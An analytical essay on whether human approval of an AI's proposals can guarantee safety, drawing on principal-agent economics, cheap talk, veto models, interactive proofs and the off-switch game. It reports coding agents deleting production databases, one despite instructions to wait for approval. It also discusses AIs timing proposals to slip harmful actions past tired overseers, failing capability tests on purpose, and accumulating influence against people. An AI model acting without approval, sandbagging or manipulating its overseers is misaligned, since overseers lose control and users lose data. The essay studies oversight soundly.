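# Can an AI That Must Justify Its Proposals to a Human Overseer Be Guaranteed Safe?

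## A machine that proposes and a person who decides

In a human-approval arrangement, an AI system proposes an action and justifies it, and a human overseer accepts or overrules the proposal before the system acts. Coding assistants work this way when they ask permission to run a command, and some plans for controlling much more capable systems use the same arrangement. A guarantee of safety is a statement that someone has proved for every case its assumptions cover. Whether human approval can carry such a guarantee is partly a question for economics and theoretical computer science. Economists have long studied how to delegate work to a party that knows more and may want something else, and computer scientists have studied how a weak checker can test the claims of a strong party it has no reason to trust.

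### A deleted database

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes moving a website to Amazon's cloud service on the evening of 26 February 2026 with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent managed the servers through Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it has created in a state file. Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the cloud as empty and started to create resources that already existed. Grigorev saw a suspiciously long list of new resources, stopped the run, and asked the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those.

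While the agent worked, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new machine. The agent unpacked it, and the old state file replaced the current one. The old file listed the live infrastructure of a course platform that he also ran. He did not notice. The agent then said it would stop deleting items one at a time and run the command `terraform destroy`. Terraform had created the resources, it explained, so removing them the same way "would be cleaner and simpler". That looked logical to Grigorev, and he let it run. The command deleted the platform's database, its network, its load balancers and every automatic backup he could see. Amazon's support staff found a copy of the database on their side and restored it 24 hours later, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

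This incident includes every step of the arrangement, though some are barely present. The agent proposed an action and justified it in one sentence. Grigorev checked the sentence against what he knew of Terraform and found nothing wrong with it. The agent did not wait for an answer, and he approved the action only by not stopping it. Then the command ran. The justification was true of Terraform in general, but it did not address the important question of which resources the state file now listed. Grigorev could have made a better check, because Terraform can list what a destroy command will remove before removing it, and that list would have included the live database. He now reads every plan and runs the commands himself.

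The coder could have required the agent to ask first. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, notes that Claude Code lets users require it to get permission before taking particular actions, and that some coders prefer to let it act alone, partly to save time.

### Schulman's leash

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had earlier suggested a far more demanding kind of approval in a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Schulman, 2023). He imagines a future in which AI systems do basically what people intend and outperform them at nearly every job. Companies would then have strong economic reasons to hand decisions to systems that think faster and are easier to manage, and armies and governments might do the same. To limit this, Schulman proposes a "leash" that requires the AI to ask a human for approval before any consequential action, such as making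 a large enough payment or firing an employee. The person must understand the rationale, costs and benefits rather than just press "Okay", so the AI might have to teach them the relevant background first and even quiz them on it. Schulman thought this challenging but feasible with the methods of 2023, and immediately useful against phishing, where an assistant might otherwise give a user's money or passwords to a fraudulent site.

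Schulman calls "leash" a slight misnomer because the model itself enforces it. The proposal therefore limits the autonomy of a system that already does roughly what people want, but it offers much less protection against one inclined to act without asking. The quiz is limited too, because it tests only whether the person has understood the explanation, not whether the explanation is right. For example, Grigorev would probably have passed a quiz on why Terraform is a clean way to remove resources it had created.

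Schulman called the idea "deeply flawed." He said people will push to get rid of the leash because it slows things down. He thought the most serious flaw was that regulators, once involved, will feel pressure to stop AI systems from doing things they ought to be allowed to do. He compared this to the New York subway, which still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. He also expected the leash to prevent many of the benefits of AI.

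The pressure to drop approval has since appeared in Claude Code. The product used to ask before running commands or changing files, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention to what they approve. Willison (2026) reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that Anthropic made automatic approval the default for new sessions on most plans from 14 August 2026. Speed was one argument for the change, and Anthropic also held that its automatic check was safer than the average human reviewer.

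### Principals, agents and mechanisms

In economics, the principal is the party that delegates a task and the agent is the party that carries it out. Delegation goes wrong when the agent knows things the principal does not and also wants something different. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) apply these terms to AI in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. They distinguish hidden information, which the agent holds before the job begins, from hidden action, which the agent takes afterwards out of the principal's sight. A used-car dealer who knows that a car is defective has hidden information. An employee who slacks off when nobody is watching is an example of hidden action. The swapped state file was another example, though there was no sign of bad intent.

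Their worked example is a gold mine whose owner cannot see how hard the worker digs. Hard work raises the chance of finding gold from one third to two thirds. The mine brings in $2,000 if the worker finds gold and $500 if not. On a fixed wage the worker gains nothing from effort and shirks, so the owner pays as little as possible and expects a profit of $1,000. If the owner instead promises $100 for finding gold and nothing otherwise, hard work adds about $33 to the worker's expected pay. In the example, that is enough to make the effort worthwhile, and the owner's expected profit rises to about $1,433 even though the owner still cannot observe the digging.

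A contract of this kind is a simple mechanism. The economist Leonid Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a rule, fixed in advance, turns the messages into an outcome. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007), written when Hurwicz shared the prize, uses the sale of a piano to show why participants might misstate their values. Erika, who owns the piano, and Peter, who might buy it, each name a price. If Peter's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. If both named their true values, they would trade exactly when Peter valued the piano more. But Erika does better by overstating her value somewhat, and Peter by understating his. Suppose each valuation is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. In the best outcome that self-interested bidding allows, they trade only if Peter's value exceeds Erika's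 by at least $250, so a piano worth $500 to her and $600 to him stays unsold.

Rules are incentive compatible when reporting honestly is at least as good for the reporter as any alternative. The piano rules are not incentive compatible, and no redesign can fully fix them. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism that leaves both parties free to walk away produces every trade that would benefit them both.

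In the approval arrangement, the AI's proposal and justification are the messages, and the overseer's policy for accepting them is part of the mechanism. But the arrangement has no counterpart to the $100. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) observes that principals usually rely on monitoring and on rewards or punishments. A principal can monitor an AI only if it is designed to let the principal see and understand what it is doing. To reward it, the principal must know what "motivates" it or assume that it responds to incentives as people do.

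### Provers and verifiers

In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with limited power that a claim is true, and the verifier assumes nothing about the prover's honesty. In a standard example, the prover claims that two balls differ in colour, and the verifier cannot tell red from green. The verifier hides the balls, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the prover can always tell. If the balls are identical, the prover can only guess, with a one-in-two chance of being right each time. A false claim has less than one chance in a million of surviving twenty rounds, so the verifier can check the claim without being able to tell the colours apart.

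Completeness is a lower bound on the chance that the verifier accepts a true claim when the prover defends it honestly. Soundness is an upper bound on the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) expresses both in terms of errors. The verifier makes a completeness error when it rejects an honest proof of a true claim, and a soundness error when it accepts a false claim. In the ball example, the chance of a completeness error is zero and the chance of a soundness error halves with every round. An overseer needs both properties, since one who rejects every proposal has perfect soundness but gets no work out of the AI.

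An interactive proof requires a claim that is definitely true or false, and a test with a known chance of exposing the claim if it is false. "The state file lists only duplicates" meets the first requirement, but "Deleting this is a good idea" does not until someone specifies what would make it one. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) casts a large language model as the prover and a human as the verifier. Its model requires claims to be definitely true or false and leaves each application to supply the test. Unlike the classical theory, it also allows for a human who makes a mistake in a check.

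### Why it is right and how the AI got there

A justification gives grounds for thinking that an action is right, whereas a faithful explanation reports what led the system to propose it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model's account of its own answer may be plausible without reflecting the process that produced the answer. They propose that the user check the content of the argument with no access to the model's internals, which they call verifiability without transparency.

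For a single action with a complete check, that seems correct. A valid proof is valid no matter how the machine found it. Conversely, Grigorev's agent may have faithfully reported why it chose `terraform destroy`, and the command was still a disaster. Faithfulness matters more when the check covers only some of the consequences, because an overseer who knows why the system chose an action has some evidence about the unchecked consequences and about what the system is likely to propose next.

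### Three conditions

Any guarantee for the approval arrangement, whichever theory it comes from, needs the following to hold:

- The AI submits the action, accurately described, before carrying it out.
- The justification carries information, in that a harmful action is harder to justify than a harmless one.
- The overseer can check the justification with the time, tools and knowledge available.

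An AI agent can act without submitting a proposal to its overseer. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives, despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a case from the following April, in which an agent misread a routine task and decided on its own to wipe a rental-management company's data, causing a 30-hour outage. Theorems about how an overseer should weigh reasons do not apply to such actions, because the overseer never receives a proposal to review.

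Grigorev's case failed the requirement that a justification carry information, because the agent could have written the same sentence about the same command whichever state file was loaded. Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that take no effort, carry no penalty and cannot be checked. They contrast it with hard evidence, which its holder can withhold but cannot fake. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) treats an AI's results on capability tests as hard evidence, because an incapable system cannot pass a test, though a capable one can fail it on purpose.

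Checking can fail even when the overseer has the relevant material. David Loker of the code-review firm CodeRabbit told Nolan about AI-written code that looked valid and might have passed a quick review, but was based on false assumptions about the company's systems and would have brought down its database. An Amazon engineer told her that some people "stop reviewing the code altogether".

### What "guaranteed" can mean

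Soundness and mechanism design provide very different kinds of guarantee. Soundness holds against every strategy the prover might adopt, including one designed to deceive this particular verifier. The results of mechanism design depend on incentives. Bergemann and colleagues look for rules under which an AI does best by reporting honestly and then following its instructions, given what it wants, what it can do and what it knows. The designer does not need to know which kind of AI it faces, but the proof covers only an AI that responds to the rewards as the model assumes.

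A guarantee can also hold in the worst case or only on average. A model that is right on 99% of some collection of questions may still be wrong on the one at hand, and its average accuracy can't be used to tell when. *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of guarantee by training a model to prove its answers to a fixed verification algorithm. The model's success is an average-case property, since it succeeds on most inputs drawn from a given distribution. The verifier's soundness is a worst-case guarantee. For any input and any model, the verifier is very unlikely to accept a wrong answer, though the user may be left without an accepted answer on some inputs.

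A model can also differ from the world it describes. `terraform destroy` removed everything listed in the state file, as it was designed to do. A rigorous proof of that behavior would not have helped Grigorev, who was mistaken about what the file contained. Machine-checked proofs attached to actions have the same problem, because the formal statement can differ from what people meant by it.

Finally, a small risk on one decision can be a large risk over thousands. Suppose a share *h* of an AI's proposals is harmful, and the overseer catches a share *d* of those. A given proposal is then both harmful and approved with probability *h*(1 − *d*). If proposals are independent of one another, the chance that all *N* of them pass without harm is (1 − *h*(1 − *d*)) multiplied by itself *N* times, so the chance that at least one harmful action runs is

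1 − (1 − *h*(1 − *d*))^*N*

With one harmful proposal in 1,000, the formula gives these values:

| Share of harmful proposals caught (*d*) | 100 proposals | 1,000 proposals | 10,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 8.3% | 58% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The lowest catch rate was measured in a test Willison describes, in which 1,053 paid testers each faced one planted dangerous command. An overseer who answers fifty requests a day reaches 10,000 in 200 days. To keep the total risk at about one per cent over those 10,000 requests, with *h* still at one in 1,000, the overseer has to catch 999 of every 1,000 harmful proposals.

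The formula assumes that *h* and *d* are constant and that proposals are independent, and each assumption is open to doubt. If an overseer's misses cluster, say because they fail to recognize one type of harmful command, the chance of at least one harmful action is lower than the formula gives, but the expected number of harmful actions is still *Nh*(1 − *d*). Approval fatigue lowers *d* as requests pile up. An AI trying to get a harmful action approved could also choose when and how to propose it, so the relevant *d* would be the overseer's catch rate on the proposals they were worst at judging.

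## What a veto is worth when the proposer knows more

An AI that chooses what to propose has an advantage even over an overseer who never tires or misreads a proposal. Economists have studied this advantage since the 1970s, at first in models where one party can only propose and the other can only accept or refuse. In later models, the proposer also knows more than the other party about what the proposal will do.

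### Take it or leave it

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a public body, such as a school board, that puts a budget to a vote. The body wants to spend as much as possible and knows what the voters want. The voters can only accept or reject the budget. If they reject it, spending falls back to a default that the law sets in advance.

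Suppose a single overseer's ideal spending level is *x*, the default is 0, and the overseer minds overshooting and undershooting equally. Both 0 and 2*x* are a distance *x* from the ideal, so the overseer accepts anything from 0 to 2*x*, and a proposer who wants to spend as much as possible asks for 2*x*. An overseer who would like to spend $10 million therefore approves $20 million, and is no better off than with no proposal. The veto protects only against outcomes that the overseer believes are worse than the default. Grigorev would surely have stopped the destroy command if he had known what the state file contained, but he believed running it was better than leaving the duplicates in place.

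A bad default weakens the veto further. If the default is *d* below zero, the overseer accepts anything up to 2*x* + *d*. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. Voters will approve a more expensive new bridge if the old one is worse, although cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same new bridge either way, provided it was worth building. They also found that voters can be better off if the proposer may raise some tax without asking them, because a refusal then no longer means spending nothing. They proposed a test in Oregon, where a school district's default budget depended on a base from 1916. All else being equal, districts with a low base should have larger budgets today.

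For an AI agent, the default is usually that nothing happens. That is fine when the task is optional but harmful when the company's website is down, so an overseer may then reasonably approve a fix that they would otherwise refuse. Romer and Rosenthal also assume that the proposer has no control over the default. But an agent halfway through moving a database has already changed the default, because a refusal would now leave the database partly moved.

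### What a biased adviser can convey

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, voters know exactly what each budget would do for them. In the standard model of cheap talk, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), a decision-maker depends on a better-informed party for that knowledge and cannot check what that party says.

Suppose an overseer has to decide how much to spend on servers. The right amount, in millions of dollars, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the AI knows what it is. The overseer's loss is the square of the difference between the amount spent and the right amount. The AI's loss is calculated the same way, except that its preferred amount is 0.1 above the right amount. The overseer knows about this bias.

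If the overseer believed the AI's reports, the AI would report 0.6 when the right amount was 0.5. An overseer who expected this would subtract 0.1, the AI would then add 0.2, and so on. The overseer therefore can't rely on exact reports. Sobel and Crawford proved that in every equilibrium (a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing only its own), the AI in effect reveals only which of several intervals the right amount falls in.

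Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, derives the intervals for this case. Given an interval, the overseer's best choice is its midpoint. At the boundary between two intervals, the AI must be indifferent between the two midpoints, since otherwise it would misreport amounts close to the boundary. If *b* is the bias and *a*ₙ is the *n*th boundary, this gives

*a*ₙ₊₁ = 2*a*ₙ − *a*ₙ₋₁ + 4*b*

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b, which here is 0.4. Two intervals fit between 0 and 1 if their lengths are 0.3 and 0.7. Three do not fit, because the second and third would have to be at least 0.4 and 0.8 long. The AI can therefore only tell the overseer whether the right amount is below or above 0.3, and the overseer spends 0.15 or 0.65 accordingly. When the right amount is exactly 0.3, the AI wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both.

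The average squared error within an interval of length *L* is *L*²/12, and the right amount falls in that interval with probability *L*. The overseer's expected loss is therefore (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. Without advice, it would be 1/12, or about 0.083. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the second interval would have to be longer than the whole range, so the AI can convey nothing.

This hurts the AI too. Its expected loss is the overseer's plus *b*², or about 0.041, and it would do better if it could commit to reporting honestly. The overseer's loss of 0.031 is the best result cheap talk can achieve here, but it is not guaranteed, because there is always an equilibrium in which the overseer ignores every message. The theorem about intervals is correct, although its original proof contained incorrect statements. Kono and Kandori (2021) found them and repaired the proof in *Corrigendum to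 Crawford and Sobel (1982)*.

### Handing over the decision

If the overseer lets the AI decide, the AI spends 0.1 too much every time. The loss is 0.1², or 0.01, about a third of the loss from deciding on the AI's advice. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed more generally that a principal does better by delegating to a better-informed agent than by asking for its advice, as long as their conflict is not too large compared with the principal's uncertainty.

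For the server example, the expected losses are as follows, taking the most informative equilibrium in each case:

| Bias | Distinct messages | Loss if the AI advises | Loss if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.083 | 1 |

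Delegation is the better choice up to a bias of about 0.29. This is a strong argument against human approval only if the overseer can be confident that the bias is small. An overseer who keeps the decision can always ignore the AI, so their loss need never exceed 0.083, while the loss from delegation grows with the square of the bias and has no limit. An overseer who does not know the bias has to average over the possibilities. Suppose there is a 99% chance that it is 0.1 and a 1% chance that it is 3, in which case the AI would spend $3 million too much. Delegation then has an expected loss of about 0.1, which is worse than never consulting the AI, and nine tenths of that loss comes from the 1% case. Safety researchers worry mostly about cases like the second, which the economic argument for delegation does not cover.

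Delegation can also do worse than advice when the conflict of interest is modest. In Deimen and Szalay (2017), the expert chooses what to learn. An expert who will make the decision learns only what it wants to do itself, but one who has to persuade somebody else may find it worthwhile to learn things that are equally useful to both. The paper describes a class of problems in which this makes advice better than delegation.

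### Keeping a veto

Human approval falls between these arrangements, because the AI picks the proposal and the overseer can only block it. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off than delegating outright, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. That seems odd, since a principal with a veto doesn't have to use it.

The AI anticipates the veto. Suppose that a refusal means spending nothing, the right amount is 0.05, and the AI would like 0.15. If proposing 0.15 revealed the right amount, the overseer would refuse, because 0 is closer to 0.05 than 0.15 is. The AI therefore has to keep its small proposals from revealing the exact right amount. In one equilibrium, it proposes 0.1 whenever the right amount is below 0.1, 0.3 when the right amount is between 0.1 and 0.2, and otherwise exactly what it wants. The overseer approves all of these proposals and would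 refuse any other, so it never refuses anything in this equilibrium. The expected loss is about 0.0107, slightly more than the 0.01 from full delegation.

Mylovanov (2004), in *Veto-Based Delegation*, shows that the result depends on the default, which is what happens after a refusal. If the overseer can choose the default, a veto can do better than delegation. With a bias of 0.1, the best default is to spend 0.9. The AI then proposes what it wants, up to 0.9, and the expected loss falls to about 0.0087. Mylovanov proves that if the agent's bias always points in the same direction, a veto with the right default can match any other fixed rules without payments or lotteries.

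This result is the closest the classical literature comes to a theorem in favour of human approval, but its conditions fit AI oversight badly. People who want a veto for safety usually want a refusal to mean that nothing happens. In the example, the default is close to the top of the range, so a refusal would trigger $900,000 of spending. The smaller the bias, the more extreme the best default becomes. The overseer must also give up the right to amend proposals. An overseer who can edit a plan will use what it reveals to correct for the AI's bias. The AI will anticipate this and reveal less, which returns both to cheap talk and a loss of 0.031. *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal* (Kolotilin, Li and Li, 2013) shows a milder version of the same effect. A principal who commits only to a restricted set of decisions gets better information than one who stays free to choose anything, and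 can do better than by delegating the decision.

A veto can also help by discouraging bad proposals. In *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication*, Marino finds that a veto beats delegation at any feasible level of conflict if it leads the agent to drop low-quality projects the agent would otherwise carry out, and if such projects are common enough. This is probably the strongest argument for human approval in this part of the literature.

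### Yes or no

Many approval requests involve no amount, because the command either runs or it doesn't. Suppose an action's value to the overseer is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, and doing nothing is worth 0. The AI gets an extra 0.1 from acting, so it recommends every action worth more than −0.1. Those actions are worth 0.45 on average, so an overseer with no other information does best to approve them all, which has the same result as letting the AI decide. About 9% of the approved actions are harmful. In the model in *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014), asking for advice likewise amounts to delegating the decision when the principal is uninformed and the agent's bias is small.

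If the AI always wants approval, whatever the action is worth, its recommendation carries no information. But Wolitzky describes an example, from work by the economists Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, in which a party that cares only about acceptance can still say something useful. A seller has two goods, and the buyer will take at most one. The seller doesn't mind which one the buyer takes, so it can honestly say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. By the same logic, an overseer might learn more by asking an AI to rank two plans than by asking whether one plan is good. But if the seller earned even slightly more from one good, it would have a reason to name that one every time, and Wolitzky says it is unclear how robust such equilibria are.

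### Formal and real authority

So far the overseer has had no way to investigate. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) allows for investigation and distinguishes formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision).

In their model, a superior and a subordinate each investigate a set of possible projects and learn either everything about them or nothing. More effort raises the chance of learning everything. A superior who has learned everything picks their own favourite, whatever the subordinate recommends. A superior who has learned nothing approves the subordinate's suggestion, because at least one project would be a disaster and choosing blindly might mean picking it. The subordinate then has real authority, though the superior could overrule them at any time.

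Let *E* be the chance that the superior is informed, *e* the chance that the subordinate is, and *B* the value to the superior of their favourite project. The subordinate's favourite is worth a fraction *α* of that on average. Before the cost of investigating, the superior expects

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

If the superior is informed about one decision in five, the subordinate is always informed, and *α* is 0.8, the superior's expected payoff is 0.84*B*. That is a good result for the superior, but the subordinate has controlled four decisions in five.

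Rubber-stamping is the right policy here because Aghion and Tirole assume that the subordinate's favourite project never harms the superior. Suppose instead that the subordinate's favourite is also the superior's favourite 80% of the time and otherwise does damage *D*. Rubber-stamping is then worth 0.8*B* − 0.2*D*, which is negative when *D* is more than four times *B*. In a footnote, they consider a case in which one of the relevant projects would cause a loss and the subordinate has evidence that the superior can verify. An uninformed superior then approves only after seeing evidence that rules out the harmful project. So an overseer who cannot tell which plan is best may still be useful if the AI can prove that a plan is not the disastrous one.

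Anything that makes it harder for a boss to investigate proposals gives the subordinate more real authority. Aghion and Tirole name overload and urgency among the causes, and mention outside members of a thesis jury who get involved only once the thesis is finished and then have little choice but to accept it. This loss of control also has a benefit for a company, because subordinates look harder for good projects when the boss is less likely to overrule them. Aghion and Tirole conclude that, in a sense, the best organizations always run with overloaded managers. If an AI searches equally hard whether or not anyone might overrule it, its overloaded overseer loses control without getting this benefit.

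Their model also covers the subordinate's willingness to help the superior investigate. The subordinate gains from revealing something that would make checking easier only if the share of its own benefit that it would get from the superior's favourite project is larger than *e*, its own chance of being informed. An AI that nearly always knows the answer has an *e* close to 1, so it has a reason to make itself easy to check only if it wants almost exactly what the overseer wants, which is when checking matters least.

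### The cost of explaining and listening

Aghion and Tirole assume that the superior can verify evidence instantly and without effort. In 2005 Tirole and Mathias Dewatripont dropped that assumption. In their model the sender puts effort into explaining, the listener puts effort into following, and the chance that the listener understands is the product of the two. If each makes half of the full effort, the listener understands only a quarter of the time. If either makes no effort, the listener never understands, however hard the other works.

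Whether a request is worth the effort of understanding depends on what the overseer would do otherwise. If the overseer would approve it unread, understanding it helps only if it is harmful. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and a harmful one costs $10,000. Perfect understanding is then worth an average of $10 per request. An engineer who earns $60 an hour and needs 20 minutes to fully understand a request spends $20 of time, and does better to approve without reading. If a harmful request would cost $1 million, understanding is worth $1,000 per request and the engineer should read every one. Reading also becomes less valuable as the AI becomes more reliable, so improving the AI can rationally lead to less oversight.

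An AI that expects the overseer to approve its proposals without reading them has no reason to explain them well. The overseer could give it one by announcing that they will refuse anything they have not understood. But if an average request brings $50 of benefit, and blind approval is still worth $40 after allowing for the occasional disaster, an overseer who wants the work done will be tempted to back down.

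Dewatripont and Tirole's listener can also rely on cues about the sender, such as whether its interests seem to match the listener's, instead of working through the content. An overseer who approves a command because the last 500 were fine is using such a cue. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) models how many users choose between delegating to an AI and verifying its work. Hila argues that even when delegating suits each user, the result can be a prisoner's dilemma in which shared standards of knowledge decline.

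### Evidence that cannot be faked

Hard evidence changes the situation much more than better explanations do. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the modeling of hard evidence to separate 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in which the informed party can withhold information but cannot lie.

Suppose each plan has a safety score that is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. The AI knows the score, wants the overseer to think it is high, and loses nothing by showing a certificate that proves it. An AI whose plan scores 100 will show the certificate. The overseer can then infer from silence that the score is below 100, so an AI whose plan scores 99 also gains by showing its certificate, and the same reasoning applies to each lower score in turn. The overseer can therefore treat silence as a score of 0, and the AI discloses everything although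 no rule requires it to. This result holds however strongly the AI wants approval, whereas in the server example a bias of 0.25 was enough to end communication.

The argument depends on the overseer knowing that the AI has the evidence. Suppose there is an even chance that nobody has tested the plan, so a silent AI may simply have no certificate to show. An overseer who sees no certificate then has to average over untested plans, whose mean score is 50, and tested plans with scores low enough to hide. This average equals the cut-off for hiding at about 41, so an AI with any score below 41 stays silent and the overseer treats its plan as a 41. The overseer can fix this by requiring a test of every plan. Disclosure also becomes incomplete if the overseer cannot read the certificate, or if showing it is burdensome, because a modest score may not justify the burden.

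What a sender discloses also depends on what the sender wants. *Disliking to disagree* (Khalmetski, Le Quement and Hoffmann, 2026) studies a sender who does not want the receiver to perceive a disagreement between them. Such a sender discloses only some information, which tends to confirm what the more confident of the two already believed. If training gave an AI a similar aversion, confident overseers would be the least likely to see evidence against their views.

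Having their own sources of information may not make an overseer safer. Kartik, Lee and Suen's *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* identifies settings in which a receiver is worse off with better outside information or with more senders, because each sender responds by revealing less.

### When the overseer can check only one thing

An overseer may also lack the time to check all the available evidence. In 2004, Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein worked out the best rule for a listener in this position. In a simple version of their problem, a plan has two scores, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the overseer should accept the plan if the scores add up to at least 1. The AI knows both scores and always tries to get the plan accepted, but the overseer can check only one score.

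If the overseer picks a score at random and accepts when it is at least one half, they make the wrong decision a quarter of the time. The error rate falls to one in six if the overseer instead lets the AI choose which score to reveal and accepts only when that score is at least two thirds. The threshold has to be higher because the AI will show the higher score. When that score is exactly two thirds, the other is equally likely to be anything from 0 to two thirds, so the plan is good half the time.

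In this example, letting a self-interested proposer choose what the overseer checks works better than choosing by coin toss. Under the best rule, the overseer still accepts two in nine of the plans that should be rejected and rejects one in nine of the good ones. Glazer and Rubinstein minimized total mistakes. An overseer who cared mainly about avoiding harmful approvals would require a higher score and reject more good plans. With this kind of check, only requiring a perfect score of 1 would rule out harmful approvals. In other versions of the problem, the best rule is for the overseer to hear the proposer's claims and then choose at random what to check.

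### Do these models apply to AI?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks this literature should make people less worried about AI. Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) responds to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals or their own influence until people lose control. Hanson read this as a claim about agency rents, the extra rewards that agents collect because others cannot see everything they know and do. Economists have found many things that make delegation harder, including hidden actions, noisy outcomes and agents who can coordinate with one another, but Hanson points out that greater intelligence is not among them. Economic models typically assume perfectly rational agents, who are in effect infinitely smart, yet the rents in those models are still modest. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing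 people to run the kingdom, and doubts that the child would be worse off with more capable ones. In Hanson's view, anyone who thinks AI is radically different needs to show why.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied in 2020 that the literature offers little evidence either way. Christiano had told them that ordinary rents would be enough for the scenario if AI systems accumulated them and later used the resulting influence against people. Agency models do not cover what agents do with their gains. Carlier and Davidson thought the models even less informative about sudden catastrophes, because nearly all of them assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. Such models cannot show whether an AI will find a disastrous action that nobody had thought of. They searched for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent and consulted contract theorists, but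 found only two papers. They called the existing models brittle, because small changes in the assumptions can reverse the conclusions, and noted that most rely on courts to enforce contracts.

Hanson answered that critics can fault any theory for having unproven assumptions and conclusions that are sensitive to them. Real employers are often unaware of what their employees could do. Hanson argued that if models that ignore this had missed a large share of real agency problems, economists would have had strong reason to write models that include it. Carlier and Davidson had reported that economists expected little from models with unaware employers, because the conclusions would follow almost directly from the assumptions. Hanson replied that the same is true of supply and demand, which is still useful.

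Hanson is right that unawareness is an ordinary part of delegation and that economists could model it. The reassurance about infinitely smart agents is weaker, because the principals in those models are usually just as rational. In the server example, the overseer never loses more than 0.083 because they know the AI's bias and draw the right conclusion from every message. If the overseer instead wrongly believes that the AI has no bias and follows its reports, the AI will report whatever amount it wants spent. The overseer's loss is then *b*², the same as if they had handed over the decision. With a bias of 3, the loss is 9, even though the overseer approved every purchase and could have refused any of them.

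## When an AI gains by asking before it acts

The economic models assume that the agent submits its proposal and waits for an answer. An AI agent can often act without asking, so a guarantee also depends on whether it gains anything by asking. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes this choice for an AI that wants what its overseer wants but is unsure what that is.

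### Act, switch off or wait

The AI is considering one action, which is worth *U* to both the AI and the overseer. It can act at once, bypassing the overseer; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the overseer to allow it or switch the AI off. The overseer knows *U*, but the AI has only a probability distribution over it.

Acting at once is worth E[*U*], the average of *U* over the AI's beliefs. An overseer who judges perfectly allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, so waiting is worth

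E[max(*U*, 0)]

Since max(*U*, 0) is never below *U* or 0, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better whenever the AI thinks *U* could be positive and could be negative.

Suppose the AI believes an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, while asking first has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the overseer blocks the action whenever it would do harm.

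Waiting and acting differ only in the cases where the overseer would refuse. Waiting is better exactly when those cases are bad for the AI on average. If the refusals are unrelated to *U*, waiting has no advantage. In this example, if the overseer approves half of all requests at random, waiting is worth 0.5, half as much as acting.

### Overseers who make mistakes

Now suppose the overseer gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

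0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 20 × *e* = 7 − 13*e*

This is less than the 1 from acting without asking only when *e* is above 6/13, or about 46%. The AI in this example should therefore ask before acting even if its overseer is very unreliable.

An AI has much less reason to ask when it is confident. If it thinks the action is good with probability 0.99, acting is worth 9.7, and asking a perfect overseer raises that only to 9.9. Asking is no longer worthwhile if the overseer errs more than about 2% of the time, or if asking itself reduces the value by more than 0.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not show the toddler a big red off switch. They prove that an AI certain of *U* has a reason to avoid waiting unless the overseer is perfectly rational.

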